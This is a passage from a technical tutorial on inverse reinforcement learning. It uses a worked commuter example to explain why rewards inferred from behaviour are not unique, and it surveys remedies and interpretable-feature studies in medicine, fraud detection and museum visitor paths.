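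Cao and colleagues show that the analyst can fill the gap with any numbers at all. For every choice of soft values V(s), exactly one reward produces the observed policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The simplest choice sets every V(s) to zero, which makes the reward equal to log π(a | s). The commuter then receives −0.28 for heading towards the park and −1.41 for taking the street, and at B she receives −0.13 for going through and −2.13 for going around. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly, and the same method works for any behaviour. She never needs to look ahead, because the future is worth zero wherever she goes, and her reward for each action is set by how often she chooses it in that state. We learn nothing about her goals from this reward, because it explains her heading for the park only by her liking to head for the park.

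### Potential shaping

We can also start from one reward that fits and generate the others. Give each state s a number Φ(s), known as its *potential*, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person now collects the potential of the state she enters and pays back the potential of the state she leaves. To see why her choices stay the same, guess that the new soft value is V(s) − Φ(s). The new action value is then

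Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

because the potentials of the next states cancel. Every action open to her in s loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities do not move. The soft value also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the guess. This change to the reward is *potential shaping*.

Suppose B has a potential of 3, and A and home have potentials of 0. Heading for the park now earns −2 + 3 = +1. Going through it earns −2 − 3 = −5, going around it earns −4 − 3 = −7, and the street still earns −5. The soft value of B drops from −1.87 to −4.87, so heading for the park is worth 1 − 4.87 = −3.87, as before. The commuter's choice probabilities are therefore unchanged, but anyone reading the rewards one by one would now conclude that she enjoys heading for the park and dislikes going through it.

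The two rewards give different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose she moves to a flat beside the park gate, still ten minutes from the station by the street. The first leg now leads straight home. Under the original reward it is worth −2, against −5 for the street, and she takes it on 95.3% of evenings. Under the shaped reward it is worth +1 against −5, and she takes it on 99.8%. A potential of −4 at B would have fitted her old behaviour equally well but predicts 26.9%. By varying the potential, an analyst can get any prediction between 0% and 100% without worsening the fit to the existing record.

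The false predictions arise because the shaped reward credits the 3 units to the action of setting off towards the park, although arriving at B earned them. Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, let the reward depend on the next state as well. A bonus in their form would disappear when the first leg stopped leading to B, and the prediction would return to 95.3%. An analyst who sees only the old environment cannot tell which part of the +1 is such a bonus, although some neural-network methods try to separate it by learning a shaping term alongside the reward.

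Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in states that the person visits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) states the converse of the derivation above, that every reward yielding the same softmax policy as the true reward is a shaped version of it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations that never arise. For example, we cannot infer from the commuter's walks how she would feel in a street on the far side of the city that she never visits.

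### Restricting the reward to a list of features

The analyst who recovered −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery avoided this problem because the shaped reward cannot be written as a weighted sum of minutes and greenery. Under that reward, the street takes 10 minutes and earns −5, which requires a weight of −0.5 per minute, but the first leg takes 4 minutes and earns +1, which requires +0.25. The analyst had two log odds and two weights to fit to them, so only one pair of weights was possible.

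The price is that the answer depends on the list. Suppose the lane to the gate might itself be pleasant or unpleasant, and the analyst adds a third feature for it, with weight c. Writing m for the weight on a minute and g for the weight on greenery, the two log odds now require

2m + g = 2

4m + g + c = 1

These are two equations in three unknowns. If the lane is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, c is 0 and a unit of greenery is worth six minutes, as before. If the lane is worth +1, the weights on minutes and greenery become −1 and +4, and a unit of greenery is worth four minutes. If the lane is worth −0.5, the weights become −0.25 and +2.5, and a unit of greenery is worth ten minutes. All three sets of weights predict the same walks. The answer from the short list was definite because we assumed that the lane did not matter.

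On a larger network, the same few weights must fit many log odds, so a poor fit would be a sign that the list of features is wrong. A wrong list can still fit well, though. If the commuter's true reward were the shaped one, her choices would exactly match a reward based on minutes and greenery, and no amount of data from the same streets would reveal the error.

Another common restriction lets the reward depend on the state but not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour can contradict this assumption, so it is partly testable. The commuter's choices at B contradict it. Both actions there lead home, so if the reward depended only on the state, they would have equal value and she would choose each half the time. She goes through the park on 88.1% of her visits to B. An analyst could repair the model by treating the park and the path around it as separate states.

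Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some third state offers a choice between them, or if a chain of such links joins them. When each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, behaviour determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, only if every state is linked to every other. Otherwise, the analyst can add value to one group of states and subtract it from the group that always follows without changing any choice.

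### Assuming the reward of one action

Economists often fill in the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*. Suppose an analyst knows that going around the park is worth −4 and taking the street is worth −5. The action value of going around is then −4, and since log π equals the action value minus the soft value, the soft value of B is −4 + 2.13 = −1.87. Going through the park must be worth 2 more than going around, or −2. At A, heading for the park must be worth 1.13 more than taking the street, or −3.87, and subtracting the soft value of B leaves −2 for the first leg. The analyst has recovered the original rewards without using any features.

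The inferred rewards now depend on the anchors. Suppose the analyst sets both to zero, as though taking the street or going around the park were a neutral default. The same steps give +2 for going through the park and −1 for the first leg, and the fit is still perfect. For the commuter's new flat, however, this reward predicts that she will take the short way home on only 26.9% of evenings. The correct figure is 95.3%. The error comes from assigning zero reward to a ten-minute walk. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

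In some settings, it is easier to justify fixing one of the rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can stop at any episode, after which she neither pays nor reads, so the researchers set the reward for stopping, and everything after it, to zero. They could then estimate what each further episode was worth and compare pricing schemes. The assumption is plausible, but it implies that giving up at a cliffhanger feels the same as giving up after a dull chapter. If it feels different, the estimated rewards for the episodes will include that difference.

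Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An anchor action is the special case in which that policy always takes the same action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests a medical use, in which the reference policy is standard care and the average comes from historical records of patients' outcomes. This replaces an arbitrary zero with a measurement, but it assumes that the recorded outcome is exactly what the doctor is pursuing. If the records measure survival and the doctor also cares about pain, the anchor will be wrong in every state where the recorded outcome differs from the doctor's objective.

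### Watching the same reward in a changed environment

Comparing the commuter's choices before and after her move is one remedy that requires neither features nor anchors. After the move, both actions at A lead home, so her choices there depend only on immediate rewards. If she takes the first leg on 95.3% of evenings, the log odds are 3, so the first leg earns 3 more than the street. Before the move, the first leg and the value of B together were worth 1.13 more than the street, so the value of B is 1.13 − 3 = −1.87. Adding this value to the log probability of each action at B gives rewards of −2 for going through and −4 for going around. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same number can be added to the rewards of both actions at A, which never affects a choice because every walk includes exactly one of them.

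Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two people share a reward but face different transition probabilities, both policies must come from the same r, which gives one equation for each action in each state:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The unknowns are the two sets of soft values, 2n numbers in total. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine these numbers, and with them the reward, up to a constant. If no reward satisfies all the equations, the analyst learns that the two people did not have the same reward.

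Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether two environments "differ enough". The rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors gives the number of independent equations. With n states, a rank of 2n − 1 is necessary and sufficient, since one constant always remains free. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the number required. It was also high enough for two versions of a 100-square grid in which the setting that controlled how often the agent's moves went astray was 0.4 and 0.2. An analyst can run this check before collecting any behaviour to see whether a planned comparison could work.

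Passing the check does not guarantee a useful estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose the commuter doesn't move, but a neighbour starts driving past the gate and takes her straight home on one evening in twenty. In principle, this small change identifies the value of B, just as the move did. But the log odds at A rise by only one twentieth of the loss she avoids at B, so the analyst has to multiply the observed change, and its error, by 20. The value of B is −1.87. With 100 evenings observed before the change and 100 after, its standard error is about 6.7, compared with about 0.5 for the move.

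The remedy also requires the reward to stay the same when the environment changes, and the person to know about the change. A commuter who has just moved may still be learning the routes, or may care less about greenery now that she can see the park from her window. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person whose surroundings change over time could replace several people, and note that economic environments change constantly. All their tests use simulated agents that adapt perfectly and have fixed rewards.

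Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from choices in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that if one state variable evolves independently of actions and the rest of the state, observing any number of people is not enough to determine the reward. For example, the commuter gets the same weather whatever she does, so her dislike of rain itself, however strong, does not affect her choices. Her choices do show whether rain makes the park less attractive relative to the street.

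A list of features can help here too. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by chance. Observing the firm in two environments gave 552 independent equations, but identification needed 799. They then restricted the reward to three quantities from a firm's accounts: sales, the depreciated capital stock and investment. This let them recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, because they knew the right three quantities in advance.

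### People with different planning horizons

Observing people with different discount factors can substitute for observing them in different environments. Suppose a second commuter has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0, so she ignores everything beyond the next step. At A she compares −2 with −5 and heads for the gate on 95.3% of evenings. Her choices reveal the immediate rewards, and comparing her choices with the first commuter's gives the value of B. Rolland and colleagues show that the choices of two people with different discount factors in the same environment can determine a reward up to a constant, provided that the available actions lead to sufficiently different places.

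The calculation requires the analyst to know both discount factors. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the impatient commuter has a discount factor of 0.5. Solving the same equations then gives a value of −3.75 for B instead of −1.87, and a reward of −3.87 for going through the park instead of −2. This false reward fits both commuters perfectly, and it is the only one that does, up to the harmless constant at A, so the uniqueness of the solution here is not evidence that it is correct.

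In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in three small simulated worlds. One motivation was intensive care, where doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, perhaps because they want the same outcome but give different weight to reaching it soon. In one of the worlds, with two simulated decision-makers, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had exactly one reward that fitted, again up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With three decision-makers, only the true discount factors had any reward that fitted, in all three worlds.

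Yao and colleagues observed that different planning horizons identify both rewards and discount factors, but only on a grid of candidate values in three designed worlds, with rewards that depended only on the state. They did not prove the result in general, though Rawat and Rust cite their work as showing it. Yao and colleagues also point out that their algorithm for noisy choosers matches observed behaviour only within a tolerance, so it accepts more rewards than the theory allows. With real people, it is also hard to find several who want exactly the same thing and differ only in patience.

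A deadline can similarly help an analyst infer a single person's reward. At the last step before it, only the immediate reward and the final payoff remain, so the analyst can infer immediate rewards from late choices and how the person values the future from earlier ones. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the analyst knows the final payoff, and the person's options lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. The analyst needs many traces, because the policy changes at every step and must be estimated separately for each one.

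### The size of the weights

None of these remedies can show how strongly a person feels, because the size of the weights cannot be separated from the rationality parameter β. Van der Laan and colleagues, like most of the field, set the noise to 1 and measure rewards in units of it. A commuter whose weights are all twice another's makes trade-offs at the same rates, but she may either care twice as much about everything or care equally and choose more carefully.

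Trade-off rates are therefore safer to interpret than raw weights, especially when comparing them. Suppose an analyst fits the commuter's morning and evening walks separately, and she pays more attention in the morning because she could miss her train. Every morning weight will be larger. An analyst comparing the raw weights might wrongly conclude that she likes greenery more in the morning, but the trade-off rate would be the same for both walks. Weights fitted to attentive walkers will also make distracted walkers look more predictable than they are, even if both groups want the same things.

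A trade-off rate avoids only this problem of scale. It still depends on which features are listed. In the example of the lane to the gate, the value of greenery varied between four and ten minutes depending on the list.

### Reporting every reward that fits

An analyst who doesn't trust any of the extra assumptions can report the set of all rewards compatible with the behaviour, called the *feasible reward set*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several people who all act imperfectly. It drops the softmax rule, and the analyst instead sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best possible. A reward belongs to the set if everyone's behaviour stays within their limit under that reward.

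For the commuter, the method gives a range of trade-off rates between time and greenery. Rewards are measured in minutes, so each minute has a reward of −1 and a unit of greenery is worth k. The street is then worth −10, the park route k − 14, and her average walk −12.84 + 0.67k. If the analyst assumes her average is within one minute of the best route, k must lie between 2.8 and 6.4 minutes. If a neighbour with the same tastes always walks through the park and does at most half a minute worse than the best route, k must be at least 3.5. Both people's constraints hold when k is between 3.5 and 6.4, which includes the true value of 6.

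Adding people to the record can only shrink the feasible set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a new person will shrink it if he does things that nobody else in the record has done, and does them often enough relative to his declared shortfall. They also show that the set can shrink towards the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the record behaves nearly that well. They construct cases where a maximum-entropy estimate remains wrong by a fixed amount while the feasible set becomes arbitrarily accurate.

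Instead of making an assumption about noise, the analyst declares how competent the person is, and that declaration can be wrong. The commuter's average walk falls 0.85 minutes short of the best route. An analyst who declared a shortfall of half a minute would get a range of 3.5 to 5.0 for k. This range is narrower and so looks more informative, but it excludes the true value, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. The scale of the reward also has to be fixed beforehand, as the penalty of 1 per minute did here, because otherwise shrinking all the rewards could make any shortfall acceptable.

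If rewards are not restricted to features, the set also contains useless ones, such as a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell's reward of zero did. Kim and colleagues add requirements to avoid such rewards, and cite work by Lazzati and Metelli that selects a central member of the set to represent it. A central member is convenient for training a machine, but the width of the set matters at least as much as its centre to a reader who wants to know what somebody values.

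### Predictions that hold for every compatible reward

Some predictions don't require knowing the true reward. When the council locks the park, the original reward predicts that the share of evenings when the commuter heads for the gate will fall to 26.9%. Every other reward that fits her behaviour predicts exactly the same share.

| | Original | Shaped, with 3 at B | Log-policy | Zero anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
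| Reward: street | −5 | −5 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Reward: towards the park | −2 | +1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Reward: through | −2 | −5 | −0.13 | +2 |
| Reward: around | −4 | −7 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Heads for the gate now | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Heads for the gate if the park is locked | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Takes the first leg if it leads home | 95.3% | 99.8% | 75.5% | 26.9% |

The derivation of potential shaping explains why. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, even if some actions are removed. Locking the park removes an option but doesn't change where the others lead, so the potentials still cancel. After the move to the new flat, the first leg has a different destination, and they no longer cancel. The log-policy reward then predicts no change, just as behaviour cloning would.

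Comparisons between policies in the present environment are also safe. Always walking through the park earns 1 more than always taking the street under each of the four rewards, because the potentials along any complete walk cancel except for the one at the starting point, which both walks share. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this in general. An analyst can therefore use the log-policy reward in place of the true reward and correctly compute the difference in value between two policies without learning what the person wants. They also derive confidence intervals for such differences, and for the value a person would obtain after losing some of her options, without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

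Rawat and Rust report a similar conclusion from economics, where Kalouptsidi and colleagues found in 2021 that some important classes of prediction do not depend on the identifying assumptions, but others do. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether predictions will hold in a new environment. Every reward compatible with the observed behavior gives correct predictions there if and only if also observing someone in that environment would not narrow the set of compatible rewards any further.

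They tried this in a simulated grid of 400 states where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent one square at a time. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the true reward cannot be recovered. After observing four agents, each under a different wind pattern, they recovered a reward that differed visibly from the true one but still led to the right behaviour under a pattern that none of the four had faced. Observing more agents brought no further improvement. In the simulated firm, two environments with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict investment under shocks of size 0.6.

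## Choosing components a reader can name

The commuter's weights came out at −0.5 and +3 because the analyst had decided that only minutes and greenery mattered to her. An estimator returns a weight for every component on its list, even if she never notices the greenery. Before trusting the weights, a reader needs to know what each component means and whether the person responds to it.

### What makes a component readable

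A component is readable if someone who has never seen the data can tell what it refers to in the world, what one unit of it is, and how one more unit changes the reward. Minutes meet all three criteria easily. Greenery is less readable because one unit of it is one trip through this particular park. The fraction of the path under trees would be better because a reader could go and check it.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) calls a feature *readable* if its name uses vocabulary the reader knows, *human-worded* if it is described in the way the reader would find most natural, and *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity the reader can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable, but few people could reason about what happens when it rises by one.

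A weight is an amount of reward per unit, so its size depends on the unit. If the analyst measures the commuter's time in seconds instead of minutes, her weight on time goes from −0.5 to −0.0083, although her preferences haven't changed. A reader therefore needs to know the units of two weights to compare their sizes. Many studies rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes the weights look comparable but makes each one depend on the range its feature happened to cover.

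A short list of features also helps. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features to model taxi drivers. These fit in a table, but they imply 231 trade-off rates, one for each pair, which is too many to keep in mind.

Finally, a reader should be able to state a component's effect without mentioning the others. A weighted sum guarantees this. For example, one more minute lowers the commuter's reward by 0.5 whether or not the path is green.

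### Readable components can be false

A component can meet all of these criteria even if the person doesn't pursue it. "Minutes and greenery" would be just as readable a list if the commuter came to the park for the quiet. A true component can also be unreadable, such as a fondness for certain corners that she couldn't put into words.

Readers can judge whether a list of components is readable by looking at it, but they need further evidence, such as a prediction about a changed environment, to judge whether it is true. They may mistake readability for truth because a weight with a plausible name feels like an explanation.

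### Leaving a component out

Suppose the analyst fits the commuter's walks with only one of her two components.

| Components on the list | Weight per minute | Weight per unit of greenery |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and greenery | −0.50 | +3.00 |
| Minutes only | +0.34 | – |
| Greenery only | – | +1.38 |

When either component is left out, the weight on the other absorbs part of its effect. Without greenery, the weight on minutes changes sign, because her favourite route is the longest and the model can fit that choice only by treating walking time as something she likes. Without minutes, the weight on greenery falls by more than half, because it now combines her enjoyment of the park with her dislike of the time it takes to get there.

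The minutes-only model predicts that she will go around the park on 28.8% of evenings and take the street on 14.6%, but the true figures are 9.0% and 24.5%. This poor fit is a warning that the model may be missing a component. With a longer list, the weights on the other components can often compensate for a missing one, which makes the omission harder to detect.

A missing feature can harm inference even if it isn't part of the reward. *LESS is More* (2020) considers people who treat similar options as one, such as all the ways of passing an obstacle on the right. If the park had a second path identical to the first, and the commuter saw the two as one option, she would still go through the park on 88.1% of her visits to the gate, split evenly between the paths. A softmax model counts the paths as separate options and expects each to be as popular as the single path was. With the weight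 on time fixed at −0.5, it would now infer a greenery weight of 2.31 instead of 3. In simulations, a method that allowed for similarity inferred rewards better than the softmax rule, even when it lacked two of the features that made options similar. The paper advises caution about this result, because a missing feature could in the worst case make every option look distinct to the person.

Analysts can also estimate how much information is missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with experts such as clinicians, who may act on things that nobody recorded. It represents everything unrecorded in each trace as one hidden factor, and estimates how much information that factor might hold if the expert's decisions were near-optimal. If the amount is small, analysts can be more confident in the inferred reward. The method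 doesn't reconstruct the missing information, and it relies on the expert making good decisions, since it could attribute a clinician's errors to hidden information.

### Components that always occur together

Now suppose the analyst adds quiet to the commuter's list, and the park path has one unit each of greenery and quiet while the other paths have neither. The data determine only that the two weights sum to 3. Weights of 3 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0 and 3, or 10 and −7.

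The software will report some division anyway, though the commuter's behavior doesn't determine which one. Penalizing the squares of the weights gives 1.5 to each. Penalizing their absolute sizes is the usual way to get a short list, but here that penalty is the same for every division without a negative weight. If the analyst changes the units so that the park has two units of quiet, the same penalty gives all the weight to quiet, because a smaller weight on quiet now has the same effect.

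The sum of the weights on greenery and quiet is enough to predict her walks as long as the two occur together. If a brass band starts playing in the park every evening, the path stays green but is no longer quiet. She will still go through on 88.1% of her visits to the gate if she liked the greenery, but on only 26.9% if she liked the quiet. Until someone has observed such a case, it is more honest to merge the two into one component with a name like "the park path" and report a weight of 3 for it.

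### Selecting from a long list

When theory doesn't supply a short list, analysts can start with many candidates and discard most of them automatically, for example by penalising the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the penalty in Ng and Russell's margin method favours short lists in this way.

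Another way is to screen the candidates before fitting. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates candidates from powers and products of the measured variables, then keeps those whose totals correlate with the probabilities of the traces. The powers let a reward capture how widely behaviour varies as well as its average. The method recovered rewards for simulated control tasks, where the rewards did not need to be readable. In a reward inferred from human behaviour, a squared speed or a speed multiplied by an angle would be hard to put into words.

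*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) screens in a similar way, testing each candidate separately with an F-statistic, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Interactions between features are considered only when the weights are fitted, by which point a feature that is useful mainly in combination with others may already have been discarded.

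Suppose the commuter instead values a unit of greenery at +2, equivalent to four minutes, with time still at −0.5 per minute. The street and the park route are then equally good, so she takes them equally often. One is the shortest and the other the longest, so the correlation between minutes and probability across the three routes is exactly zero. A screen that tests one feature at a time would drop minutes, even though they affect her choice as much as greenery does. Refitting with greenery alone would then give it a weight of 0.38 instead of 2.

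### Components taken from a person's history

People often respond to what happened earlier, so an analyst may want components that describe the past. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a common psychological test of risk-taking. The player inflates a simulated balloon one pump at a time, earning 10 points per pump. The player can stop at any time and keep the points, but loses them all if the balloon bursts. The bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128, so the best plan was to stop after 64. The study had 23 university students from Beijing play 30 rounds each, and they averaged 29 pumps.

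The state was the number of the pump and whether the balloon had burst. Liu and Wu's team described each state by 11 features:

- how many times the player had been in this state before
- whether the balloon burst here, and whether the player stopped here, in each of the last three rounds (six features)
- whether this was the player's average point for bursting, for stopping, or for ending a round either way (three features)
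- the number of pumps so far in this round.

Liu and colleagues fitted maximum-entropy weights to all the players, then separately to a risk-prone group that averaged 38.8 pumps and a risk-averse group that averaged 18.4. The risk-prone group had a higher weight on the number of pumps so far. The risk-averse group had higher weights on previous visits to the state, on a burst there in the last round, and on the average ending point. They conclude that risk-prone players rely on the current round and risk-averse players on what they learnt in earlier ones.

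Part of this result follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They put people who pumped more in the risk-prone group, and maximum entropy matches the observed totals, so we should expect a higher weight on pumps in that group whatever its members were thinking. Previous visits are also related to pumps. Every round passes through the first few pumps and few rounds reach the fortieth, so later states have fewer visits. A high weight on pumps and a low weight on visits are therefore nearly the same finding.

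The weight on last round's burst is more informative, since the split doesn't imply it, but it is ambiguous. A player who stops early where the last balloon burst may dislike that point or wrongly believe that it is dangerous. The list has no component for points won or lost, so the weights combine what the players wanted with what they expected.

The model's fit is little help, because the researchers left comparisons with other models to future work and the scale is hard to interpret. The average log likelihood on the withheld half of the data was −1.36 for all players, −0.89 for the risk-prone and −1.40 for the risk-averse. If −1.36 refers to whole rounds, the random bursts account for nearly all of it, because about 26% of rounds ended in a burst, each with a log probability of −4.85, which contributes −1.25 to the average. If it refers to single decisions, the model did worse than a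 coin toss, which would score −0.69. The researchers also acknowledge that 30 rounds are too few to fit each player separately, so the weights describe groups.

### Components that predict what would happen

A theory of how people decide can supply the list instead. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, start from the idea that doctors consider what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. Each component is the predicted next value of one measurement, given the patient's history h and a treatment a:

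r(h, a) = Σ wᵢ E[Yᵢ(a) | h]

For a cancer patient, the measurements might be tumour volume and side effects. A doctor who wants both to be low puts a negative weight on each, and a more negative weight on tumour volume means more aggressive treatment. These components describe the consequences of treatment, so they are better candidates for a goal than a description of the treatment itself.

The predictions have to come from medical records, in which sicker patients get more treatment. A simple model trained on such records could predict that treatment does harm. Bica and colleagues therefore used an existing neural network that corrects for this bias. They found the weights by matching feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did. The correction assumes that the records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

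They first tested the method on 10,000 simulated patients, whose simulated doctor had weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, the method came closer to these weights than the alternatives did. A version with an ordinary predictor found the right trade-off but varied much more between runs, and a version that ignored the patient's history failed. Even in this simple test, the weights don't give the trade-off in original units, because the simulation rescaled both quantities. If both scales start at zero, it divided tumour volume by 50 and side effects by 15. One original unit of side effects then counted as much as 7.8 units of tumour volume, rather than the 2.3 suggested by the weights alone.

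The real data covered 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. Readable components did not reduce accuracy here. The fitted policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, against 77.5% for the version with an ordinary predictor and 75.3% for the better of two neural-network methods with uninterpretable rewards.

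Bica and colleagues point out that the two largest weights agree with medical guidelines, because fever and a high white cell count are both signs of a possible infection. This also shows why it would be wrong to read the weights literally. The reward would then favour a drug that lowers a fever but leaves the infection alone, whereas doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat the infection. If infection itself is missing from the list, its signs receive the weight it would have had, and how that weight is divided between them depends on how often they occur together.

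The researchers offer the reward as a description of how doctors effectively behave, to be used for auditing decisions and finding differences in practice. They say they do not assume that doctors compute these quantities. The reward can serve those purposes even if it does not capture anyone's true goals, as long as the hospitals being compared have similar patients and keep similar records.

### Components built from events in the task

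Card fraud has a different structure because the fraudster can respond to the outcome of each attempted payment. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) studied records from the payment company Ant International, covering about 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments. They learned the reward from histories that ended in a fraudulent payment. An action specifies the next payment's card, device, amount, context and delay, and the state is the history of payments and their outcomes.

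The reward is a weighted sum of features, and each weight can be positive or negative. Some features describe amounts, delays and the use of cards and devices. Others multiply an outcome by a response. One such feature equals 1 if the platform has just rejected a payment as risky and the person now switches cards but keeps the same device, and 0 otherwise. It has a plain description that a fraud analyst would recognise, though products are often hard to interpret. For any payment, the analyst can multiply each feature by its weight and see which features raised the score.

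In one real case, the highest-scoring stretch showed someone retrying a fixed amount on several cards after repeated failures, then doing the same with a lower amount. He et al. turned this pattern into a rule and searched other records for it. The rule matched 35 of 885 fraudulent histories (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones (0.25%). The pattern found using the weights is therefore rare in both groups but much more common in fraud.

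Most of the evaluation tested whether artificial fraud sequences generated with the reward could improve fraud detectors. For the company's main detector, these sequences raised the AUC (the probability of ranking a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one) by 0.39 percentage points. When the reward omitted the products of outcome and response, the AUC fell by 0.26 points. For a tree-based detector, repeating real fraud cases worked better than generating new ones.

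The usefulness of generated data for training is only indirect evidence of what fraudsters want. A more direct measure compared how generated and real sequences responded to the previous outcome, which the products should capture. The method ranked fourth of six on that measure, and behaviour cloning ranked first. For patterns spanning two consecutive steps, however, the method ranked first and cloning ranked last. The researchers show the largest contributions in their example but do not publish a full list of weights, so readers cannot check whether the weights' signs make sense.

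Such a reward may also describe a habit rather than a goal. Someone who steals card details presumably wants money, and switches cards to get it. A positive weight on switching comes close to the log-policy reward, which is high for heading towards the park because the commuter often does so. The weight can summarise the habit well, but if the platform began blocking a device after one rejection, the reward would still favour switching cards even though this no longer worked.

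### When components do not add up

The fraud study needed product terms because the meaning of an action depended on what had just happened, and a plain weighted sum would have averaged the different meanings together. Suppose the commuter likes the park in daylight, at +3 per unit of greenery, but finds it unpleasant after dark, at −1. She enters the park on 88.1% of her daylight visits to the gate and 11.9% of her visits after dark. If half her visits are after dark, she enters half the time overall, and a weighted sum with a weight of −0.5 on time gives greenery a weight of +1, which describes a mild liking for the park that she never feels. Giving darkness its own weight would not help, since both paths are equally dark.

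Adding the product of greenery and darkness, with a weight of −4, fixes the model, but greenery then no longer has a single trade-off rate. A reader has to know whether it is day or night to tell how she values it. She would accept six extra minutes for a unit of greenery by day, and two extra minutes to avoid one at night.

One such exception is easy to remember, but some settings have many possible ones. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles with 13 exhibits, and any of the 78 pairs of exhibits could be an exception. Cameras had recorded the paths of 26 visitors. The researchers fitted their models to 18 of these paths, used four for validation and tested on the other four. They divided the floor into 0.3-metre squares and described each square by 15 features, which were its distances from the 13 exhibits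 and its two coordinates.

Their reward has no separate weights. It compares the features φ of a square with a learned list of 15 numbers, θ, and falls as the distance d between them grows:

r = −½ d²

If d is ordinary straight-line distance, its square is a sum with one term for each feature, so no two exhibits interact. The researchers also measured d in *hyperbolic* space, a curved geometry in which the room available grows exponentially with distance from a point. In its basic version,

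d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − Σ θᵢφᵢ)

where θ₀ = √(1 + Σ θᵢ²), and φ₀ is the same expression for the features. The square root and the arcosh each act on all the features together, so the effect of moving closer to one exhibit depends on the distance to the others.

To measure this dependence, Rusu and colleagues held 13 features at their median values and varied the other two between a low and a high value:

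interaction = r(high, high) − r(high, low) − r(low, high) + r(low, low)

The result is zero whenever the two effects simply add. For the commuter's greenery and darkness, it is −1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −4, which is the weight on their product.

The hyperbolic model with the strongest interactions between exhibits 3 and 12 and the rest of the room also came closest to the test visitors' paths and end points. It used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for a neural network. Hyperbolic models also did best in a simulated world where the known reward depended on being near two kinds of object at once. This makes it plausible that a weighted sum misses something in the gallery, though there were only four test visitors.

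The researchers then checked whether the interactions reflected real behaviour. For each pair of exhibits, they measured how much visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. This correlated with the fitted interaction at 0.52, and at 0.54 after allowing for the distance between the exhibits. In a test that shuffled the exhibit labels, the probability of such a correlation arising by chance was about 0.003. The additive models could not show this relationship, because their interactions are zero by construction.

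This correlation could also arise because visitors differ in how much they like ceramics. Some may approach every exhibit while others walk straight through, so closeness to one exhibit would go with closeness to another even if every visitor's reward were a plain sum. The correlation compares different people, whereas an interaction in a reward describes how one person's interest in an exhibit changes with what else is nearby. The check also included the visitors used to fit the model.

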